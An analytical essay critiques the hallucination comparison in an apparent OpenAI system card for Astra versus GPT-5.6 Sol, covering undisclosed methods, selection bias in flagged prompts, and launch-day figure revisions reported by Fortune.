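In the Astra system card, OpenAI compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It measures how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the reported one. OpenAI concludes that Astra makes substantially fewer errors and is significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones, especially at the fastest settings with the least reasoning.

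The results are in a chart, and the text around it discloses very little about the method:

| | What the text says |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Conversations that users flagged; no number |
| Generations per prompt | Not stated |
| Grader | Not stated |
| Confidence intervals | None |

OpenAI names no statistical test, so "significantly" may have only its everyday meaning. The company does give 95% confidence intervals for a set of jailbreak tests in the same document, so it evidently can calculate them.

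OpenAI warns that the conversations are especially prone to hallucination and that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It doesn't discuss whether this choice of prompts also affects the comparison between Astra and Sol. If the reported errors came from Sol, or from an earlier model that tends to make the same mistakes, Sol starts at a disadvantage. The problem is worst for the second measure, because a model is more likely than its successor to repeat its own old errors. Astra may well be the better model, but a fairer test would use conversations flagged for models outside the comparison, along with a random sample of unflagged conversations.

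A hallucination rate can also change after the comparison is published. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compares archived copies of the launch announcement, whose hallucination rates may come from a different test. In copies saved between 2:23 and 3:11 p.m. on launch day, the rate was 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. By 5:20 p.m. the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and OpenAI kept changing them. Fortune quotes the company as saying it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform.

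The revision reduced the gap from 8.0 points to 7.4, but it also lowered Astra's rate from about a third of Sol's to closer to a fifth. If each rate is the share of prompts with a hallucination, and each model answered every prompt once, about 75 prompts would be enough to make the revised gap significant. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference unless the test was very small. The revision is a more serious concern than chance, because with 500 prompts Astra's original rate would have had a standard error of 0.9 points, and the fixes moved it by 2.2.
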